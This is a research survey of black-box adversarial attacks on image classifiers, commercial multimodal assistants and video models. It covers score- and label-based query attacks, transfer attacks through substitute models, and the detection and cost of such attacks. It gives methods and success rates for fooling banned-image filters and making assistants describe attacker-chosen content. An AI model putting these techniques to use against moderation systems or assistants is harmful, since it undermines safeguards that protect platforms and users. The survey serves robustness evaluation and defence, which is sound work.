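In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared attacks that see different amounts of a model's output. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a random target class for each image and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or 12.75/255. With all the class probabilities, they succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, they succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624, and with the label alone, on 90% with a median of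 2.7 million. Newer attacks need far fewer queries, but access to scores still makes a large difference. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks, which see only the label, need thousands.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient by finite differences, shifting one pixel value by a small amount h and measuring how much the loss changes.

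∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. This takes one query per pixel value and one for the original image. For Inception v3, that comes to 268,204 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, point out, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. *ZOO* (2017), an early attack of this kind, avoids computing the whole gradient by picking pixel values at random and adjusting them one at a time. It measures each slope from both sides, at x + h·eᵢ and x − h·eᵢ, which costs two queries.

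An attacker often needs only a rough estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, a one-step attack used the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, and it changed the model's answer on over 60% of images. In the linear example at the start of this report, the same mix of signs would give about a fifth of the largest possible shift, or 4.7.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method behind the 2018 figures above, therefore measures slopes along a few random directions instead of every pixel value. For k random directions u₁ to u_k and a small distance σ, the estimate is

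g = (1 / 2kσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ, summing over i = 1 to k,

where F is the probability of the target class. A direction that raises F gets a positive weight and one that lowers it gets a negative weight, so the sum leans towards the true gradient. With 50 directions on Inception v3, it leans only slightly: the cosine of the angle between the two is about √(50/268,203), or 0.014. But the error is different each time while the lean is always the right way, so the progress adds up over many PGD steps.

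*Prior Convictions* proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. To do better, the attacker needs a prior, meaning some expectation of what the gradient looks like. One prior is that gradients at successive steps are very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. The other is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can treat each 5 × 5 block, for example, as one unknown, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 25. The resulting attack is called Bandits, after a branch of optimisation that learns from the outcome of each choice.

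With a limit of 10,000 queries and ℓ∞ perturbations, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. Bandits also needed fewer queries on average, 1,117 compared with 1,735 for NES. An intermediate version with only the first prior averaged 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES, but its average included harder images on which NES had failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the intermediate version averaged 1,214 queries and the full version 703. Average query counts are therefore comparable only when they cover the same images.

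### Random search with SimBA and Square Attack

SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), doesn't estimate gradients. The attacker draws a direction q from a set of mutually perpendicular directions and tries a small step along q, keeping it if it lowers the probability of the true class. If it doesn't, the attacker tries −q under the same rule. Because the directions are perpendicular and never reused, T steps of length α produce a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most α√T, so 625 steps of 0.2 give at most 5.

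Each direction SimBA tries can be a single pixel value or a smooth wave across the image. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports that a well-chosen set of waves is about as good as any fixed set can be, and improves on it by using directions from substitute models. SimBA's perpendicular directions are also a weakness, since no later step can undo a bad one.

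Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built their search around larger changes that the attacker can overwrite. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and give every pixel in the square that shift from its original value.
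3. Clip the result to valid pixel values and submit it.
4. Compute the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. If the margin is smaller than before, keep the square. Otherwise discard it.
5. Stop as soon as the margin is negative, because the model's answer is then wrong. If it isn't, go back to step 2, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, and with a budget of 10,000 queries the area of a square halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On a 224 × 224 image, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and 3. The attack uses early squares to search for large improvements and later ones to refine them, much as PGD can use a shrinking step size. Every pixel value differs from its original by the full limit ε, except where clipping reduces the difference.

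Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks because these networks pass small square filters over the image. A filter responds most strongly to a change that covers all of it. A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, inside a 4 × 9 rectangle of the same area in 14, and inside a 2 × 18 strip in none. In tests on ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

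Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries each. The averages cover successful attacks only.

| Limit | Attack | Inception v3: success, average queries | ResNet-50: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.05 | Bandits | 96.6%, 957 | 98.6%, 727 |
| ℓ∞ 0.05 | Square Attack | 99.7%, 197 | 100.0%, 73 |
| ℓ2 5 | Bandits | 90.2%, 1,486 | 93.2%, 939 |
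| ℓ2 5 | SimBA, waves | 64.5%, 651 | 87.3%, 582 |
| ℓ2 5 | Square Attack | 92.9%, 1,100 | 99.3%, 616 |

Under the ℓ2 limit, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647 on the Inception v3 images where all three attacks succeeded. SimBA looks faster overall only because it failed on the difficult images. On VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query under the ℓ∞ limit, so the stripes it starts with were enough to fool the model on at least half the images.

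These were ordinary models, and 0.05 is over three times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, so the query counts are weak evidence about robust models. For robust models, Square Attack is more useful as a check for gradient masking. In a test with an ℓ2 limit of 2 on an MNIST classifier whose gradients mislead attacks, PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy, SimBA left 87.6% and Square Attack left 16.7%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this purpose.

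### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label alone does not give the attacker a gradient. Most small changes to an image leave its label the same, so queries are informative only near the decision boundary, where the label changes. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the original with heavy noise added, and work back towards the original.

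Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from a misclassified image and takes a random walk towards the original. At each step, it proposes a small random move closer to the original and accepts it if the model's answer is still wrong. The attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. It wasted many of them by discarding every rejected move, even though each one showed which side of the decision boundary a point was on.

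HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses that information. It repeats three steps:

1. Binary search. On the straight line between the current wrong-answer image and the original, query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Gradient-direction estimate. From the boundary point xₜ, submit B images that each lie a tiny distance r away in a random direction u_b. Record φ = +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, and compute v = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + r·u_b) · u_b. On a flat boundary, about half the images fall on each side, and v points towards the side with wrong answers.
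3. Step. Move from xₜ along v by the current distance to the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the iteration. Halve the step until the answer is wrong, then return to the binary search.

The estimate works only close to the boundary, because elsewhere every φ is the same and the sum is just noise. To reduce the remaining error, Chen and colleagues subtract the average φ from each value and increase the number of images, B, as 100√t, from 100 in the first iteration to 500 in the 25th.

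On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance fell as follows:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Later attacks reduce the number of queries at different steps of this procedure. GeoDA treats the boundary near the image as flat, so one good estimate of the boundary's direction also gives the shortest path across it. SurFree makes the same assumption but uses the geometry to choose promising points without using queries to estimate a gradient. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses SurFree because of its strong ℓ2 results on small query budgets.

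RayS, an ℓ∞ attack, searches only over directions with +1 or −1 at every pixel value. It flips the signs in one rectangle at a time and uses a single query to check whether the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. It measures the distance, which takes more queries, only if the direction passes this check.

### Query counts at equal perturbation size

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared decision-based attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 by the number of queries they needed to reach the same median distance. OPT and Sign-OPT are two attacks that estimate gradients from the decision boundary. A query is flagged if the model assigns it to the class the attacker is trying to escape.

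| Median distance | Attack | Median queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 10 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| ℓ2 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| ℓ2 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| ℓ2 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | RayS | 328 | 244 |

RayS needs about one-eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump, though HopSkipJump finds smaller perturbations if allowed enough queries. Boundary Attack did much better in Debenedetti and colleagues' test than in Chen and colleagues' test, where it was still at 31.95 after 5,000 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues used improved settings from later work, which may explain the difference. Query counts from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking attacks.

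Even allowing for such differences, attacks that see only labels need far more queries than attacks that see scores. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, still had a median distance of 0.057 on the same architecture after 1,000 queries. Withholding scores can make an attack take perhaps a hundred times as many queries, but it doesn't remove any adversarial examples.

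### When some queries cost more than others

A filter for banned images is there to catch bad submissions, and each one it catches can lead to a warning or a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of cost against such a system. They propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter in October 2023, they estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook allowed 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

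Every attack in the table had at least half its queries flagged. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, which is visible, and 172 of them were flagged. At that rate, an account would face its first restriction under Facebook's rules after about nine queries. Score-based attacks do worse because they start from the banned image, so nearly every query before success is flagged. Few detectors of banned images are likely to return the scores these attacks need.

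Attack designers have begun to account for the fact that some queries are worse for the attacker than others, as in *Rewriting the Budget* (2025). But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. This argument is weaker where no answer triggers an alarm, as with a general image-labelling service, or where the attacker owns the device and can query it in private.

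### Watching for runs of similar queries

Query attacks leave another trace, a long run of nearly identical images. HopSkipJump sends at least 100 such images each time it estimates a direction. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and searching it for such runs. Such a defence is called stateful because its response depends on earlier queries as well as the current one.

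*Blacklight* (2020) reduces the computation needed for the comparison by storing a compact fingerprint of each image, designed so that near-copies have similar fingerprints. Its developers report that it often detects an attack after a handful of queries. They also simulated attackers who could obtain a perfect gradient from each query, and detected 100% of attacks modelled on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those modelled on PGD.

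The defender has to decide how similar two images must be to count as suspicious. A loose threshold catches more attacks but also flags people who upload several shots of the same scene. If one legitimate query in 10,000 raises a false alarm, a service with ten million queries a day gets 1,000 false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that follow from this trade-off.

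*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that adaptive attacks can still defeat stateful defences. Detection is worth having anyway, because it makes attacks slower and more expensive.

### How realistic the budgets are

Most recent research still counts every query equally. Two 2026 papers proposing defences against score-based attacks, *Dashed Line Defense* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, define the attacker's budget as a plain number of queries. The table below converts four query counts from this section into time and money, using one service's limit or price for each column. According to Chen and colleagues, Google limited its image-labelling service to 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. Clarifai's image filter cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500 in 2018. Twitter allowed 2,400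 posts a day in 2023.

| Attack on one image | Queries | At 1,800 a minute | At Clarifai's price | At 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, untargeted, 8/255 | 328 | 11 seconds | Free | Same day |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, 8/255 | 3,591 | 2 minutes | $3 | 1.5 days |
| NES with scores, targeted, 0.05 | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $22 | 5 days |
| NES with labels only, targeted, 0.05 | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $6,500 | 3 years |

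An attacker can realistically make 5,000 or 10,000 queries to a paid service that limits only the rate of queries. Ilyas and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google's service in 2018, although the service returned scores for only some of the classes. An attacker can't realistically make that many queries to a platform that suspends accounts after ten violations, whatever its rate limit.

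Rounding is another obstacle, and laboratory tests usually leave it out. Real services expect 8-bit images, in which the smallest possible change to a pixel value is 1/255, or 0.0039. Chen and colleagues set HopSkipJump's test distance r to the current distance to the original divided by the number of pixel values. At an ℓ2 distance of 10 on a 224 × 224 image, r is about 0.00007, so rounding would erase the differences between the images the attack submits. Debenedetti and colleagues made RayS use steps of 1/255 for their commercial test and think this step size is probably why the detector was so much harder to fool than their laboratory models.

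A tester should submit 8-bit images, report total and flagged queries separately, and set the query budget from the service's limits and penalties. If those penalties allow only a few flagged queries, an attacker is more likely to compute the perturbation on another model and submit the finished image once.

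## Attacking a model through a substitute

An attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute, a model the attacker owns, and so avoid sending the target a run of similar queries that its owner could detect. But the attacker is then optimising against the substitute instead of the target, so success on the substitute is weak evidence of success on the target.

### Why perturbations transfer and why PGD overfits

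Networks that learn from similar photographs learn similar fragile features, so their input gradients share a component. Suppose the gradient of model m is gₘ = s + rₘ, where s is the same for every model and rₘ is specific to model m. If each rₘ is three times as long as s and unrelated to the others, the cosine similarity of two models' gradients is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. For a 224 × 224 image, this is about 39 times the typical value for two random directions.

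Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, averaged perturbations from ten classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, to find what they had in common. They compared the average with the image's fine detail, measured by how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. Perturbations from a single classifier were almost unrelated to this detail, while the average had a cosine similarity with it of about 0.2 in magnitude. The paper gives the sign as negative in one place and positive in another. Negative is more plausible, because sharpening the images before the attack lowered the success rate of targeted transfer attacks from 10.7% to 4.1%.

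Plain PGD does not distinguish s from rₘ. In the example above, most of each step goes into rₘ, and PGD keeps fitting rₘ long after the substitute's answer has changed. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports this overfitting in attacks on multimodal assistants, which are chat models that accept images. The attacks changed photographs so that substitute networks would represent them like a chosen target image. Matching the whole images at every step gave the closest match on the substitutes but the lowest success rate on the assistants.

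### Momentum and random input changes

Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, so a direction has to recur before it has much influence. Dong and colleagues' MI-FGSM repeats

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁,
xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and μ, often 1, sets how much of the past to keep. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is +1, +1, −1.5 and +1 in four successive steps, an attack without momentum reverses at the third. With μ = 1, the running sum is 1, 2, 0.5 and 1.5, so the pixel value keeps rising.

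Momentum doesn't help against every model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared update rules in the same attack on three assistants that newer models have since replaced. Momentum raised the success rate on Claude 3.7 from 46% to 57%, but lowered it slightly on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adam, an optimiser that uses momentum and also rescales each pixel's step, did best on all three.

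Another remedy is to change the image at random before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions or brightness. The three standard versions are:

- DI (diverse inputs) uses ∇ₓL(T(x), y), where T resizes the image by a random amount and pads it with a border. With a set probability, it leaves the image alone instead.
- TI (translation-invariant) uses W ∗ ∇ₓL(x, y), which blurs the gradient with a small kernel W. This approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies but needs only one gradient computation.
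- SI (scale-invariant) uses (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(x/2ⁱ, y), summing over i = 0 to m − 1, so it averages over progressively darker copies.

*RobustBlack* (2024) compares attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 and reports success rates of 57.8% for MI-FGSM, 71.3% for DI and 43.6% for TI. TI was designed mainly to get past defended models, which may explain its weak result here.

Newer attacks often use random crops. Zhao and colleagues show that if K crops give gradients of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is at most

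σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K.

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.19σ². More crops can't reduce it below 0.1σ². In one test, using only one crop per step reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 57%.

### Intermediate features and the backward pass

The last layers of a classifier are specific to its own decision boundary, so some attacks aim at an earlier layer. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) first computes the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to a layer's activity f(x). It averages this gradient over many copies of the image with random pixels removed, which gives a weight Δⱼ for each unit j. It then solves

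minimise Σ Δⱼ · fⱼ(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attack suppresses activity that supports the correct class and strengthens activity that opposes it. Averaging over damaged copies of the image removes weights that depend on only a few pixels.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give evidence against relying on the final layer alone. They measured how similarly different networks arrange the same 1,000 images and found that some pairs of late but non-final layers agreed better than the final layers did. Their attack therefore aligns several late layers at once and avoids early layers, where image features do not yet correspond to text.

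Other methods change the backward pass. In a residual network, each block computes zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + hᵢ(zᵢ), so the gradient can pass either through hᵢ or along the shortcut that skips it. The skip gradient method replaces the usual factor 1 + ∂hᵢ/∂zᵢ with

1 + γ · ∂hᵢ/∂zᵢ, where 0 < γ < 1.

With γ = 0.5, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 along a path through ten blocks, but does not shrink along ten shortcuts. The attack therefore relies more on low-level features, which different networks are more likely to share. A related method, LinBP, ignores the on-off switching of rectified linear units in the later layers during the backward pass. Both methods leave the forward pass unchanged, as BPDA does. Unlike BPDA, they are used when the substitute already has a usable gradient, and their purpose is to find one that transfers.

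### Ensembles of substitutes

Averaging over several substitutes reduces the private parts directly. The simplest version solves

maximise Σ wₘ · Lₘ(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

with weights wₘ that add up to one. In the earlier example, averaging nine gradients shrinks the private part from three times the length of s to the same length. The cosine similarity with an unseen model's gradient then rises from 0.1 to 0.22.

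One substitute can still dominate the average. Nie and colleagues therefore maximise the average agreement with the target image minus a penalty for the variance of that agreement across substitutes and altered views. LGV instead makes several substitutes from one network by continuing to train it, saving its weights along the way and attacking different saved versions in turn. It succeeded on 90.1% of images in the *RobustBlack* comparison.

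### Generators and universal perturbations

All these attacks optimise each image separately. A generator is a network G that produces the perturbation in one pass:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x)).

The attacker trains G to raise the substitute's loss over a large set of images, and the tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, keeps the perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit. Training is slow, but each new image is then quick to perturb. AnyAttack, a recent generator for attacking assistants, was trained without labels on a large image–text dataset. Li and colleagues measured its success rates at 42% on GPT-4o and 23% on Claude 3.5, well above those of most earlier methods, although its perturbations had a repeated pattern that was easy to notice.

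A universal perturbation goes further and uses the same δ for every image. Later methods replace the original image-by-image algorithm with ordinary gradient steps on batches:

δ ← Clip(δ + α · sign(Σ ∇ₓL(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ))), summing over the images in the batch.

The attacker doesn't need the training images. Mopuri and colleagues' data-free method feeds only the perturbation δ to the substitute and maximises Σ log‖hᵢ(δ)‖₂, where hᵢ(δ) is the activity of layer i. A perturbation that strongly activates every layer can mask the features of any image the attacker adds it to. Other methods train on unrelated or artificial images instead.

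Universal perturbations are convenient for an attacker who can't compute a new perturbation for each image, but they usually transfer less well. The one in the *RobustBlack* comparison misled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 8.9% of images, the lowest rate of the 11 attacks. Early papers reported high rates mostly on the network used to compute the perturbation.

### Targeted transfer and the logit loss

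Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones, because a perturbation that makes the substitute predict the chosen class may make the attacked model predict a different wrong class.

The usual cross-entropy loss makes targeted attacks harder to transfer. Its gradient shrinks once the substitute is nearly certain of the chosen class t, and the gradient's direction depends heavily on which other class the substitute scores highest. The logit loss is −z_t, where z_t is the logit of t, so the attack always follows ∇ₓz_t. It continues to add evidence for t after the substitute is certain, which helps because another network may require more evidence to predict t.

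Zhengyu Zhao, Liu and Larson showed in 2021 that attacks using the simple logit loss can compete with much more elaborate targeted attacks if they run for several hundred steps. Earlier comparisons had stopped after a few steps, before the attacks converged. The loss also helps beyond classifiers. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) tested how models answer prompts about perturbed images transferred from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, two open vision-language models. Most transfer techniques added little, but the logit loss nearly doubled the targeted success rate.

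### Between convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into a fixed grid of square patches and compares every patch with every other, whereas a convolutional network passes small filters over the image. Mahmood and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial examples transferred poorly between the two, so an ensemble of substitutes needs both kinds if the target's design is unknown.

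Zhao and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a small shift in the image changes which pixels fall into each patch, which drastically changes a transformer's gradient. When two crops overlapped by 60%, the transformer's gradients in the shared region had a cosine similarity below 0.1. The gradient of a ResNet-50 stayed much the same.

Patch size also matters between transformers. Zhao and colleagues ran their attack with different pairs of substitutes and measured its success on three assistants:

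| Substitutes | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two with 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two with 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four with mixed patch sizes | 99% | 67% | 97% |

An evaluator who used only the first pair would have concluded that Claude 3.7 was highly robust. These models are out of date, but the lesson about choosing substitutes still applies.

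### CLIP and closed assistants

Many assistants use a vision encoder to turn an image into vectors, which they pass to a language model. CLIP is a family of open encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a closed assistant uses can use CLIP as a substitute.

AttackVLM established the basic method in 2023. It changes a photograph so that its CLIP vector resembles that of a target image, which worked better than matching a target caption. In the same year, Dong and colleagues tested Google's Bard with perturbations computed on several substitute models. Bard described 22% of the images wrongly and rejected another 5%. Both methods were far less effective when they had to produce a particular description. In Li and colleagues' later tests, AttackVLM succeeded on at most 2% of images and Dong and colleagues' method on at most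 9%.

Li and colleagues' own method, M-Attack, made targeted attacks practical:

1. Take a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the perturbed photograph and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target image.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two crops' vectors in each of three CLIP encoders, and average the results.
3. Take one sign-gradient step to raise the average, and clip the change to the ε limit.
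4. Repeat with new crops, 300 times in all.

Cropping makes each part of the photograph contain some of the target's content. Rotating or shifting the image also worked fairly well, but random colour changes did not. Removing the ensemble cut the success rate by 40%.

To measure success, Li and colleagues asked the assistant to describe both the perturbed photograph and the target image. They then had a language model score the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and counted a score above 0.3 as a success. They also listed keywords for each target by hand, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". On GPT-4o, 95% of the attacks passed the similarity test and 82% produced at least one keyword, but only 13% produced all of them. Most successes therefore put the wrong main object into the description without reproducing the whole scene.

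Several 2026 attacks build on M-Attack. Zhao and colleagues average ten crops per step and add images similar to the target. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) hides parts of the photograph from an open assistant to find which regions most affect its description, then concentrates the perturbation there. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also matches local features. It groups each image's patches into ten clusters and pairs the clusters across the two images, giving less weight to clusters without a good counterpart.

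The table gives targeted success rates at an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, without queries to the target during the attack.

| Source | Score needed | Image pairs | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | GPT-4o 95%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0.3 | 100 | GPT-5 93%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.5 | 1,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4%, Claude Opus 5 75.6%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2% |
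| Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | GPT-6 Astra 60%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% |

All the models in the first three rows now have newer versions, but the last row shows that current assistants are still vulnerable. Adding two substitutes of other kinds to the CLIP encoders raised the rate on GPT-6 Astra to 73%.

The perturbation limit is high, however, since people often notice changes half that size. At a limit of 8/255, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of images against the GPT-6 models. At 4/255, no attack they tested succeeded on more than 20% of images.

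Longer reasoning has not solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues reached 98% on o3, an older reasoning model. Its responses sometimes mentioned strange visual artefacts but still described the attacker's target. Nie and colleagues found that increasing reasoning effort did not reliably protect models and could strengthen the attack.

### Why reported rates disagree

Comparisons of transfer attacks have often favoured the newer method. Admix, which blends small amounts of other images into the input, normally computes 15 gradients per step and DI computes one, so running both for the same number of steps gives Admix far more computation. When Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues re-evaluated attacks on ImageNet classifiers under fairer settings in 2023, DI beat the later methods based on input transformations. Admix's 99.95% success rate in the *RobustBlack* comparison needs the same check before it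 counts as evidence of a better idea.

Step size can matter as much as the method, so a baseline that looks weak may only be badly tuned. Zhao and colleagues measured 46% for M-Attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash with steps of 0.25/255, and about 87% with steps of 1/255.

Tests on assistants also depend on the scoring rule. The results below are all for M-Attack:

| Source | Score needed | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
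|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0.3 | 81% | 9% |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.5 | 30.9% | 42.5% |

A stricter threshold could explain the lower rate on Gemini but not the higher rate on Claude, which must come from differences in the substitutes, image pairs or prompts. With a threshold of 0.9, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a success rate of only 3.1% for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Untargeted tests instead count low similarity as success. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) requires similarity to the original photograph to fall below 0.5, so a vague description may be enough.

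The judge is another source of error. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had people check 300 samples, and these reviewers agreed with the automatic score on 93.7% of them, which supports the 0.3 threshold as a rough test of the main subject. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge all their main results, including those on GPT-6.1 Sol itself. They also used only 100 pairs, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Their tables list rates of 60%, 68% and 69% for the same attack on GPT-6 Astra.

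Jia and colleagues ran the most controlled of these comparisons, giving their attack and six others the same five substitutes, ε and number of steps, and testing them on the same 1,000 pairs. Across six commercial assistants, the average success rate was 0.6% for AnyAttack, 34.8% for M-Attack, 53.7% for Zhao and colleagues' version and 75.0% for Jia and colleagues' attack. Nie and colleagues also used identical substitutes for the attacks they compared, and measured success rates of 36.2% for M-Attack and 77.1% for their own method on ten assistants. The two studies report similar rates for M-Attack, and both show large gains from better use of the same substitutes. Neither tested the other's attack, so their results do not show which of the two is stronger.

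## Perturbing video

An attacker can perturb a video one frame at a time with the methods described so far. Because video models combine information across frames, changing one frame can also affect how the model processes later ones. However, a change that is invisible in a still image can show up as flicker in a video, and on a live stream the attacker doesn't know which frames the model will process together.

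### How video models combine frames

Most research on video attacks uses action recognition, in which a model names what a person is doing. The models combine frames in four main ways:

- A CNN+RNN model runs a convolutional network on each frame and passes the results to a recurrent network, which updates a memory at every frame.
- A 3D convolutional network uses filters that extend over time as well as across the image. C3D takes clips of 16 frames, and each of its filters covers three consecutive frames. I3D builds its 3D filters from those of a trained image network.
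- A two-stream model has one network for the colour frames and another for optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves between neighbouring frames. Changing one frame alters two flow estimates, the one before it and the one after.
- A video transformer compares patches across time as well as space, so a patch in the first frame can directly affect how the model reads the last.

Most of the results below come from the first three designs. Transformers have since replaced them in many systems, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

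A C3D clip has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values. Many attacks search a smaller space:

| What the attacker chooses | Unknowns for one C3D clip |
|---|---|
| Every value in every frame | 602,112 |
| One noise pattern, shifted and resized differently in each frame | 37,680 |
| One pattern, either in a single frame or repeated in all of them | 37,632 |
| One weight for each of 64 patches per frame | 1,024 |
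| One colour offset per frame | 48 |

A smaller space of perturbations is easier to search, but the perturbations usually have to be larger. A colour offset moves all 12,544 pixels of a frame the same way, so in a linear model with random weight signs its effects mostly cancel. It typically shifts the score about 1/112 as much as moving each pixel in its own best direction.

### Changing only a few frames

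Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, looked for perturbations that leave most frames unchanged. They penalised the sum of the ℓ2 norms of each frame's perturbation, Σ‖δₜ‖₂, where δₜ is the perturbation of frame t. A perturbation of norm 2 in one frame has the same overall ℓ2 norm as perturbations of norm 1 in each of four frames, but the penalty is 2 for the first and 4 for the second, so it favours changing fewer frames. They could also restrict the changes to chosen frames.

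"Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos" tested CNN+RNN models on UCF-101, a set of YouTube clips showing 101 actions. With 40 frames per video, perturbing the first eight fooled the model on every video, perturbing the first four on 91.8%, and perturbing only the first on 59.7%. The average perturbation was about 28 times as large when only one frame was perturbed as when all 40 were.

The attack works because the recurrent network carries the effect of the perturbed frames forward in its memory. Later, clean frames also got the wrong label, although in one example the last four returned to the correct label. Models that average the frames have no such memory. Perturbations computed on one recurrent network fooled other recurrent networks on 82% to 97% of videos, but fooled an averaging model on only 67% to 77%.

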